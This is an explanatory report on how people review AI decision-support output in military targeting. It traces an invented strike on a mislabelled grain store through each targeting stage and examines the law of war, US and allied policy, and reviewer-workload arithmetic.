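# Human Review of Military AI at Machine Speed: Methods and Limits at Each Stage of Targeting

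## From raw data to a strike: where AI works and where people review

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or other action to each target, and check the result. Most of this work happens at desks. Intelligence staff gather images and reports, analysts work out what a place or person does for the enemy, lawyers and planners examine the case, and a commander approves a list before any crew takes off. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners, cites a Pentagon intelligence specialist's rough estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work.

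Armed forces brought AI into this process because sensors collect more data than people can look at. When Ekelhof wrote, a single drone video feed took at least three technicians to watch and report on, and analysts got through only 10 to 15 percent of the footage. Software now does part of that watching. Platforms such as the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, also combine many kinds of data and support targeting decisions.

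A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people findings, rankings or recommendations, but leaves the decision to them. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems by whether they describe the current situation, predict what may happen, or prescribe what to do, and notes that one system may do all three. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). Some equipment can be either. For example, the American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode,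 in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if a person supervises and can intervene. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard that requires people to understand what a system does and be able to change it, not merely be present. Ekelhof found wide support for the idea but no agreement on whether people should control the weapon, certain functions of the weapon, or each attack.

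### One building, seven stages

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, divides the targeting cycle into six phases, beginning with the commander's objectives. Staffs often run several phases at once. AI has little part in setting objectives so far, so it is easier to see where software and reviewers work if the process is divided into seven stages that start with raw data and end with the assessment after a strike.

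Suppose a satellite photographs a building on the edge of a town. An army stored ammunition there until three years ago. A farmers' cooperative now rents it to store grain, and about thirty people work inside during the day. The force operating the satellite does not know about the change.

The first stage is data collection and record-keeping. Armed forces collect new images and intercepted signals, and they also keep long-term files on places. US regional commands maintain their own target databases, and their staffs also search a national database, which for many years was a system called MIDB. It gives each facility its own ID number. Software can sort the new images and flag places that look different from last year, as well as entries that nobody has reviewed for a long time. A person can look up an entry's date and the report behind it. In this case, the entry reads "ammunition storage"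 and is six years old. It was correct when an analyst wrote it, so the error is hard to spot now.

In the second stage, detection and data fusion, image-recognition software marks the building, a fence and five heavy trucks, and other software combines those detections with the force's other information about the same spot. People have a fair chance of catching plain recognition mistakes at this stage. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a panel on which Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, said that current systems find objects in satellite images more easily than they suggest actions, and that their findings pass through people who can notice errors. An analyst can see whether an object is a truck, but its purpose is harder to determine. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, warns that staff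 usually cannot observe a target's function directly and may have to speculate about it. Here, the software's confidence score goes up because it has found heavy trucks at an address with an ammunition label, although the trucks carry grain. The label and the trucks seem to be two sources that agree, but the trucks suggest ammunition only to someone who already believes the label.

Analysts then develop the find into a nomination, a possible target put forward for checking and approval, and open an electronic folder on it. US folders are sets of web pages that software compiles from shared databases, so the old label appears in the new folder without anyone typing it. Analysts also study how the building fits into the enemy's wider ammunition supply. This work can take months for a whole network, and Ekelhof expected it to be among the next candidates for automation. AI can also nominate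 targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that mark people as possible targets because their daily movements resemble those of existing suspects.

Vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a nomination is accurate and current, belongs to this third stage and offers the best chance of finding the grain. An analyst could ask for a month of images, compare the trucks with army models, or find somebody who knows the town. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting by the intelligence agencies optional. They reserve it for targets that the commander considers easy to mischaracterise or possibly in civilian as well as military use, because vetting everything would strain the agencies and take effort away from the riskiest cases. Ekelhof thinks staffs should vet every target before nominating it for attack, because skipping the check could lead to an unlawful strike. The worry about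 capacity is real, but the selective rule depends on somebody knowing which targets are risky, and staff have no reason to request vetting if the file lists only a military use. Even when the agencies do vet a target, the commander does not have to follow their answer.

Procedure can require staff to address some questions at this point. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes a rule that staff should not vet a folder without at least minimal notes on collateral damage, the unintended harm that a strike may do to civilians and civilian property. Such a rule makes someone fill in the field but cannot ensure that the entry is accurate.

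The fourth stage, validation, checks whether the law, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force) and the commander's guidance allow an attack on a vetted target. Software can compare coordinates with the list of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, and can help estimate collateral damage, for instance by mapping essential infrastructure nearby, but it does not make the legal judgement. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the panel in Woodcock's report that an algorithm's output is only ever a technical proxy. Recognising the shape of a tank does not establish whether a force may lawfully attack it at that moment.

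A lawyer who reads the folder on the grain store will probably approve the strike. The legal reasoning will be sound, because an enemy's ammunition store is a lawful target, but the facts in the folder are wrong. The estimate of collateral damage covers the houses across the road and leaves out the thirty workers, whom no record mentions. Under US doctrine, a strike whose expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that numbers alone must not settle such decisions, but an estimate that is too low keeps the case with more junior people, who have less reason to look again.

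The fifth stage is prioritisation and the choice of weapon. A draft list often holds more targets than a force can strike in the period, so planners rank them and draw a line where aircraft and munitions are likely to run out. For each target they work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the effect they want. AI can rank the targets and suggest weapons for them; Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. A planner can ask why a target ranks where it does and whether another would serve the same purpose. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher on teams of people and machines, thought that users were more critical when shown several options with their advantages and drawbacks than when shown only the action with the highest score. The planners of this strike might have chosen to hit at night, when the building is empty, if someone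 had told them that it fills up in the morning.

In the sixth stage, approval and execution, people work from much less evidence. Staff condense the long folder into a short brief, planners build a presentation from many briefs, and the commander approves, rejects or amends the list. The unit that receives the task then plans the mission, and people check again that the target is at the location given in the file and still matters to the operation. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. AI can help by tracking the target and reporting movement around it. The crew can see people in the open, a vehicle missing from the brief, or a building of the wrong shape. In this example, the building has the right shape and stands at the right coordinates, with trucks outside, as described in the brief.

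In the last stage, assessment after the strike, software can compare images from before and after to estimate the damage. People can ask whether the strike achieved its purpose and whom it hurt, although Ekelhof points out that civilian harm may not be visible from the air and can require someone on the ground to find it. Images of the grain store show a collapsed roof, and a first report would count the strike as a success. An alert analyst might ask why no stored ammunition exploded. If nobody asks, the database will record a destroyed ammunition store, and anyone who later trains or tests the software on such records will count the original mistake as a correct answer.

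### Planned over months, or found within minutes

The grain store went through what the US military calls deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to put a target into a plan or into the daily orders for aircraft. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that a force finds or decides to attack too late for that, usually within the current 24 hours. The US Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones, since a force can plan a strike on a mobile launcher weeks ahead or discover a building the same day. Time-sensitive targets are those the joint force commander has singled out for immediate response because they threaten friendly forces or will soon be gone. Staff can identify them during planning too, but forces mostly strike them through dynamic targeting.

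The quick version compresses the same work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing identity and exact position, and the legal and collateral-damage checks fall under "target". The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour as in planned work but accept less detail. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may carry out almost all of these steps alone, with what the Joint Chiefs call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Intelligence agencies can also shorten their part. The Joint Chiefs' manual on developing targets, *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), sets a timeframe for "expedited" vetting.

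Faster review can have the advantage of fresher evidence. A crew that has watched a launcher for ten minutes has more recent information than a planner with a six-year-old file, and the information on a planned target can go out of date before the strike. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that fighters use as a command post and then leave. A week later, local people may have moved back in. But the crew lacks background and the time to get questions answered. To make up for this, commanders settle as much as they can beforehand, including which kinds of target qualify, how much risk to civilians they will accept and who may approve a strike. Part of the review is therefore done by judging a category of target before anyone has seen the particular one, and the people on duty only have to decide whether that target fits the category.

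Forces can also slide from one mode into the other. Ekelhof reports that NATO members ran short of prepared targets within days or weeks of starting operations in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011, and against Islamic State. A staff that runs short has to find new targets during the operation. That is when software that nominates targets quickly is most attractive and reviewers have the least time.

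### Why the last approval may control little

The commander who approved the strike on the grain store was a human in the loop by any definition, and could have refused but had no reason to. The building's classification came from an old record, software had added trucks as supporting evidence, and staff had cut the folder down to a page that may not have shown the record's age. Ekelhof describes this as a chain in which earlier decisions limit later ones. Software that selects which data people see can therefore shape a strike as much as a weapon does, and possibly more, even though it cannot fire anything. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly argue that having a person in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and that several systems may have worked on a case before that person sees it.

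One reply, which Ekelhof also makes, is that a long process gives many people a chance to stop an error, and that good software may show a commander more of the battlefield than any staff could. Both points depend on the checks being able to fail separately, because otherwise several protect no better than one. In the invented case, nobody asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, and the analyst who opened the folder, the lawyer, the planner and the crew all relied on the same old entry, so their agreement added little evidence. If one of them had looked at evidence from outside the file, the process might have caught the error, as its defenders expect.

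Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law on the same panel as Davison, drew the more radical conclusion that meaningful human control is a poor standard for decision-support systems. The standard relies on the idea of a person who judges independently of the machine, but in practice nobody can separate the person's influence on a decision from the machine's. It also encourages a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree. Her criticism is a stronger argument against treating control as a yes-or-no test than for dropping the standard, since one can still ask what a particular reviewer was able to find out and do.

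### Four conditions for real review

Davison worried that the person would become a spectator or a "rubber stamp". The safeguards he and others propose amount to four conditions, which apply to every reviewer in the chain, not only the last.

The first is time. Klonowska observed that a user with one hour and a user with five will deal with the same system quite differently. After other work, a reviewer must have enough time left for each case to ask someone a question and get an answer, which takes much longer than reading a summary.

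Reviewers also need independent information. Davison spoke of cross-checking so that the user does not rely on the machine's output alone. A recent photograph might provide an independent check if the person examining it has not already read the label, but a second screen that draws on the same database does not.

The third condition is competence with both the subject and the tool. A reviewer should know what an ammunition store looks like and where the software tends to fail, so someone must have tested the software beforehand. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe automation in targeting as decision support and warn staff against relying on it for expertise. Explanations from the software can help, though van Diggelen noted that users may not have time to read long ones.

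The last condition is that reviewers have the authority to refuse. Blanchard and Bruun argue that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. A reviewer who can hold a nomination until someone shows it is sound has more authority than one who must prove it wrong before holding it. The legal duties on attackers are relevant to which level of authority a force should give its reviewers.

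In the invented case, no one person met all four conditions. The commander could refuse the strike but had only the brief to go on. Analysts at the intelligence agencies might have found the cooperative if anyone had asked them, but they could only have advised. The crew could break off the attack, but they had only a few minutes to look at the building, and it matched its description.

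## What law and military doctrine require of a reviewer

Under the law of war, the duty to check a target falls on people, whatever software they use. The main text for a reviewer is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include the staff who prepare a target as well as the commander who approves it. They must:

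- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, as a hospital does
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

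The article also requires warnings where circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, planners must choose the one that puts civilians in the least danger.

Much depends on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) uses the definition from a later treaty on mines and booby traps: whatever is practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

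The law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them when they decided, so the strike on the grain store could be a lawful mistake, depending on what the staff could have done before approving it. The building was not going to move, its entry was six years old, and an analyst could have asked for a month of images, so a check seems to have been practicable. The crew had a different duty, which was to stop the attack if an error became apparent, and nothing visible from the air revealed this one. In a planned attack, most of the responsibility for verifying the target therefore falls on the staff, who have more time and more sources than the crew.

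More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but they are also bound by customary law, which is general practice that states accept as law. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists all four duties above as customary rules. The US government has criticised the study's method and words some rules differently, but the US law of war manual requires feasible precautions and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Israel also accepts proportionality and precaution as binding principles.

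### Why proportionality is not a score

Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage changes with the situation. Suppose the building really did hold ammunition and staff expected a strike to kill five civilians. If the shells supply guns that are firing on a town that day, a commander might reasonably judge the attack proportionate. If the front has moved and the enemy can no longer reach the store, the expected deaths are the same but most of the advantage is gone. Software trained on past approvals would learn how earlier commanders weighed other attacks in different circumstances.

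Several states, including the United Kingdom, hold that military advantage should be judged for the attack as a whole, not for its isolated parts, so a single judgment may cover several coordinated strikes. That does not justify setting one acceptable level of civilian harm for a whole category of target. In the Galić case in 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. To meet that test, a commander must be able to explain the decision about the particular attack.

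An estimate of how many people are in a building at noon and at midnight is still better than a guess, and software may produce it sooner. But Human Rights Watch worries that commanders will apply the law to information they cannot check. The estimate for the grain store left out thirty workers, so even a commander who weighed it carefully would have reached the wrong result.

### Reviewing the tool before anyone uses it

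Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC study does not list this duty among its customary rules, and lawyers disagree about whether it binds states outside the Protocol. The United States reviews the legality of its new weapons under its own policy, which predates the Protocol.

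It is less clear whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. A program that sorts images is not a weapon, but the article also covers methods of warfare. A method of warfare is roughly a way of fighting, and a force that starts using software to find its targets has arguably changed its method. Each state decides for itself whether the article applies and need not publish its reviews.

Human Rights Watch argues that such systems need thorough testing because attackers can meet their duties under Article 57 only if they can foresee how their tools will perform. However, simulations and trials show only part of how probabilistic systems behave, and data from one war may be a poor guide to another. The organisation concludes that using a tool whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate breaks the law, even if it harms no civilians.

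That conclusion applies better to weapons than to software that produces leads. Intelligence staff may follow up a tip from an unreliable informant if they confirm it elsewhere, and they could treat a nomination from poorly tested software the same way. The objection is much stronger if they use the software's output as the confirmation. Lawyers reviewing a decision-support system would therefore have to examine how staff will use it as well as how the program performs, and repeat the review when the software, the data or the theatre of war changes.

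### What the US directive covers

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department did not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 text. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the environment. That is a fair reason not to set one level for both a missile-defence battery and a planned bombing, but without a definition,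 reviewers cannot tell when their own part in a decision has become too small.

Other requirements are more concrete. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and they must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

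These rules would also be useful for decision-support systems, but the directive mostly does not cover them. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system does include functions that point out possible targets to operators or rank selected ones, as long as an operator still decides which to engage. The directive therefore covers such software on an armed drone, but does not seem to cover the same software on a computer at headquarters.

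A lawyer might stretch the directive to cover a targeting platform, because it takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary, which includes related equipment along with the weapon itself. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fit. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would require new definitions, which suggests that the present ones are inadequate.

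Including decision-support systems might change less than expected, because purely semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The classification is the same whether the operator accepts a nomination after a glance or spends a day on it.

The directive's main safety goal has a similar limit. It is to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. That definition covers a missile that hits the wrong building. In the grain-store case, the commander meant to hit the building, but the reason for choosing it was wrong. The workers' deaths might still count as unacceptable collateral damage, but the directive's weapons tests would not have found the old label.

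Staff who use decision-support systems must still follow the law of war, which applies to every attack, and the department's 2020 AI principles, which call for appropriate judgment and care, auditable methods and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are a few sentences long and don't specify how to review a target nomination.

### The revision of 2026

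The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the existing rules.

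Another part of the memorandum may matter more for decision-support systems. It rescinds the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance under it, and orders a replacement policy for AI in national security systems generally. All such AI must be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Suppliers also have less say under a Pentagon policy, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The remaining limits would then come from the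 law and the department's own rules.

Some senators want to put more of those rules into statute. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill, which would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, the Arms Control Association reports. Covered systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the department would track failures and near misses in a central repository. If the final law covered decision-support systems, a reviewer could see from such records that the software had raised its confidence in the grain store because of an old label. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

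### Verification is a duty, but vetting is optional

The law requires US commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff let them decide whether to ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. These positions are compatible because the law does not prescribe a procedure, and a commander's own analysts may verify a target well without outside help. But the fact that doctrine did not require vetting is a weak justification for failing to check a target. If an agency could have examined the file in the time available, vetting was feasible, and the commander needs another good reason for going without it, such as equally strong evidence from elsewhere. A lack of time is harder to claim because an expedited form of vetting exists.

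The same reasoning applies when agencies do vet a target and doubt it. Doctrine allows the commander to proceed, but a commander who knows of the doubt will find it harder to claim later that the available information supported the attack.

Validation cannot make up for a missing check on the intelligence. During validation, the lawyer asks whether the force may attack an ammunition store with these features in this place. If no one has vetted the intelligence, the lawyer must either question the facts as well or assume them.

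### What Israel and the United Kingdom say they require

In a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, the Israel Defense Forces described their information systems as tools for analysts. They said their directives require analysts to examine each identified target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the force's own restrictions. Staff must also assess the military advantage and expected collateral damage of each target individually. As written, this rule is stricter than selective vetting. But the statement did not explain what makes an examination independent, which matters a great deal if the analyst consults the same data as the software. Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, whose reporting Human Rights Watch cites, described checks of about 20 seconds, which would be hard to reconcile with the stated rule.

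The United Kingdom has joined Additional Protocol I, so Articles 36 and 57 bind it as treaty law. In a 2022 policy statement, its Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that people might exercise control by setting a system's limits beforehand. The British phrase is no more precise than the American one. But JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on AI throughout defence, also covers software that only advises people, which makes British policy broader in this respect than Directive 3000.09. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, treats the formulas of Australia's partners as different policies built on the same law.

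### International texts in late 2026

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. States asked the group to work out elements of an instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts have included measures to reduce automation bias, which means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. These measures address operators of weapons that can engage targets without human intervention, so they would not protect an analyst reviewing a list of nominated targets. In July 2026 Just Security reported that the main goals of the UN effort remained out of reach, partly because states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

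The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy addresses the reviewer's problem more directly. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, which began as a US initiative and explicitly covers decision-support systems. Endorsing states agree that people who use or approve military AI should be trained to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not binding, and nobody inspects whether states provide the training.

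The summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar commitments. States issued a call to action in The Hague in 2023 and a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them. Human Rights Watch objects that such texts discuss "responsibility" so abstractly that they can obscure duties that already bind states. This seems right for reviewers, since Article 57 already requires more of them than these declarations do.

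A separate discussion of decision-support systems has begun at the UN. States and other groups met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI, held under a General Assembly resolution of December 2025. Human Rights Watch, which wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, asked states at the meeting to focus on AI that informs the use of force. It also called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

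One practical reason to keep the two subjects apart is that delegates who cannot agree on a definition of autonomous weapons will not find it easier if they also have to cover software with no weapon attached. The risk of separating them is that a state could escape stricter rules on autonomous weapons by having someone click "approve". A separate process makes sense only if the rules on autonomous weapons do not count such a click as human intervention.

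### Does speed change what is feasible?

Article 57 sets no minimum time for a review, though some critics have proposed one. The dispute over machine speed is therefore about what counts as feasible when the attacker has chosen the pace. Human Rights Watch accepts that this depends on circumstances, including operational constraints. But it argues that a party that shortens the time for verification by adopting AI-enabled methods cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for omitting precautions. In support, it cites work by the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, but no treaty provision or judgment that settles the point. The argument is a serious interpretation of the law, but states may reject it.

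Those who take the opposite view can point out that the definition of feasibility includes military considerations, and that speed is one of them. Armies have always moved quickly to surprise an enemy or to limit the danger to their own troops, leaving themselves less time to check. If attackers could never cite a lack of time caused by their own choice of pace, few could cite a lack of time at all. Under such a rule, someone would also have to decide how much time the attacker would otherwise have had.

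Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks what causes the time pressure in a particular case. When a launcher is about to fire, a crew has only minutes, whatever its headquarters would prefer. The grain store would still be there next week. If software produced two hundred nominations that morning and staff could spend only ten minutes on the grain store, they were short of time because someone had decided to process all two hundred, and the commander could have struck fewer. There may be a military reason to hit many fixed sites at once, for instance before the enemy empties them, and a reviewer should take it seriously. But it has to be a reason for attacking these sites now, and a general wish for a higher tempo does not seem enough.

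A shortage of time can explain why staff left out a precaution, but it gives them no grounds for believing that a building is military. Since 2023 the US law of war manual has directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. That presumption is a reason to give reviewers the authority to hold a nomination until someone supports it. If the information is a six-year-old entry, the reviewer has to judge whether it is still enough to indicate a military objective.

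Supporters of faster analysis also argue that it leaves time for more precautions. The White House says that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". If software compares a year of images in a few minutes, an analyst could use the time saved to find someone who knows the town. The legal standard would then rise too, because a search that was once impracticable would be easy. A force with such software would have less excuse for trusting an old label than a force without it.

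How forces use the time they save therefore matters. Human Rights Watch cites ASGARD, a digital targeting system that British forces tried out in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. Human Rights Watch also reports that senior US officials gave AI much of the credit for the tempo and scale of the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Neither example shows that anyone skipped a check, and a force could in principle strike faster and verify better. But the promoters and officials advertised speed and volume. If a force spends the hours it saves on more targets, it cannot also count them as time for more precautions.

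## What calculation shows about reviewers, time and missed errors

A force that wants someone to check every target needs enough people to do it:

reviewers needed = targets per day × minutes per target ÷ usable minutes per reviewer per day

Assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a force nominates 1,000 targets a day and that each deserves an hour of checking. Assume also that a reviewer on a 12-hour shift spends 80 percent of it, or 576 minutes, on reviews. The force then needs about 104 reviewers. If it has only 20, each target gets about 11.5 minutes. (Real strike rates and staff numbers are a separate matter.)

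The assumption that reviewers can be busy 80 percent of the time is generous. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators of automated systems did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At 70 percent, the force needs 119 reviewers. If reviewers work five days in seven, the force must employ about 146 to have even 104 on duty.

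The formula covers a single check, but an analyst, a lawyer and a planner all handled the folder on the grain store, so the calculation has to be done separately for each job. A force with 100 analysts and four lawyers could give each target almost an hour of analysis and just over two minutes of legal review.

Forces prepare target lists long before a war, so a large number of strikes in one day does not prove that reviewers rushed. If staff built the list of 1,000 targets over six months, or about 125 working days, they had eight to check each day, and one reviewer could have spent an hour on each. The one-day calculation then applies to re-checking whether anything has changed since. If a re-check takes ten minutes, 18 reviewers can cover the whole list in a day.

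Whether ten minutes is enough depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer could easily confirm in that time that the folder is complete and the coordinates match, but those checks would have missed the farmers' cooperative. Requesting new images takes the reviewer a few minutes, but the images may take a day to arrive. A force can therefore have enough reviewers and still strike before their questions are answered.

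### Delay starts before reviewers run out of time

Nominations do not arrive evenly through the day. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer takes cases in order, and both the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of reviews vary at random. The average time a case spends in the system, including the wait, is:

1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

If a reviewer can complete 12 reviews an hour and 9 cases arrive each hour, a case takes 20 minutes on average from arrival to completion. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, it takes two hours, though the review itself still takes only five minutes. A 28 percent increase in arrivals therefore makes the delay six times as long. The reviewer is still idle about 4 percent of the time, but cannot save that time for when several cases arrive together. At 12 or more arrivals an hour, the average wait keeps growing for as long as cases keep arriving at that rate.

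A reviewer near full load has to delay cases, skip some or skim. Delay would have done no harm at the grain store, but a missile launcher may be gone in two hours. Skipping reduces coverage as nominations rise. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, derives the general rule that if review capacity is fixed, the share of cases admitted to review must shrink in proportion to the growth in demand. Twenty reviewers who spend an hour on each target can check 192 a day, which is 19 percent of 1,000 nominations and less than 10 percent of 2,000. Skimming is probably the hardest of the three to detect afterwards, because it keeps the queue short and leaves a complete set of approvals in the records.

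Skimming can even be rational when other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models staff who check drafts produced by AI, where every minute spent on one draft delays those behind it. The best policy in the model is to check a draft only if its apparent risk of error is above a threshold. The threshold rises if delay is more harmful, and falls if missed errors are more harmful or the reviewer is better at finding them. In one example, reviewers pass drafts unchecked if the apparent risk is below 11 percent. When risky drafts become more common, the extra checking creates congestion and the threshold rises to 33 percent. Reviewers also spend less time on each draft they check than they previously spent on equally risky ones.

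A force could lower the threshold by treating a mistaken strike as an enormous loss. But the rule depends on the apparent risk, which was low for the grain store because its file looked sound.

In the same model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if the time spent checking its output, plus the expected time spent repairing errors that slip through, is less than the time people would need to do the job by hand. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes a related argument about nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and verifying an AI system's detection may use up the time the system saved.

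In Bartolucci and Vivo's model of an office, missed errors return as complaints and corrections to the team that missed them, so managers eventually notice. Targeting staff who approve a mistaken strike may never learn of the error, especially if the assessment afterwards records a destroyed ammunition store. Their queue would then look efficient however many errors got through.

### What a shorter review misses

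Some targets may need no more than eleven minutes. How much a short review misses depends on a curve that a force would have to measure for its own staff and its own kinds of target. Bartolucci and Vivo use a plausible shape, in which each extra minute catches fewer errors than the one before and some errors survive any amount of review. If every error gets through when nobody looks, the share missed after *r* minutes is:

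*f* + (1 − *f*) × e^(−*kr*)

Here *f* is the share of wrong nominations that no amount of review will catch, and *k* is the reviewer's skill. If 50 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, an hour's review catches 80 percent of them, and *f* is 10 percent, then *k* is about 0.037 per minute and the results are as follows.

| Minutes per target | Reviewers needed for 1,000 a day | Wrong nominations missed, out of 50 |
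|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 20 | about 35 |
| 30 | 52 | 20 |
| 60 | 104 | 10 |
| 120 | 208 | about 6 |

On these assumptions, increasing the number of reviewers from 20 to 104 prevents about 25 wrong approvals a day, and doubling that number prevents about four more. The first rows would show fewer wrong approvals if most errors were obvious, such as coordinates in the middle of a hospital, since reviewers would find those within a minute or two.

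Reviewers in this example miss at least five errors, however long they take. Anyone who reads only the folder will miss the grain store error, which is one of the five. Studying a month of images is a different kind of review, with a different value of *f*, and someone doing it could catch the error in less time than a colleague takes to read the folder twice.

### A second reviewer helps only if the errors are separate

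The reviewer who spends an hour on each target lets 10 wrong nominations through. If a second reviewer examines everything the first approved and also catches 80 percent of the errors, 2 remain. This assumes independence, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. If all 10 errors come from stale database entries and both reviewers rely on the database, the second may catch none, leaving all 10. If half of the errors have that shared cause, about 6 remain.

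To tell which of these situations it is in, a force needs to know how often the second reviewer catches errors the first has missed. It cannot work this out from each reviewer's separate catch rate.

Reviewers who share no records can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong nominations are easy and any reviewer catches 95 percent of them, while 10 are hard and any reviewer catches only 20 percent. One reviewer still misses 10, eight of them hard. A second reviewer with the same skills, working alone, would miss six or seven of those 10, rather than the two expected if all errors were equally hard to catch. A better second reviewer would find different errors hard. Someone who knows the town, for example, might recognise the cooperative at once but be very bad at telling one army truck from another.

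Reviewers also reject valid targets. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of the 950 valid targets, the force loses 95 of them to stop 40 wrong ones. Seven in ten rejections are then mistaken, and a commander who checks a few could easily conclude that the reviewers are too cautious. An independent second reviewer with the same habits would stop 8 more wrong nominations and reject about 86 more valid ones. Losing valid targets matters because some may be guns that go on firing at a town.

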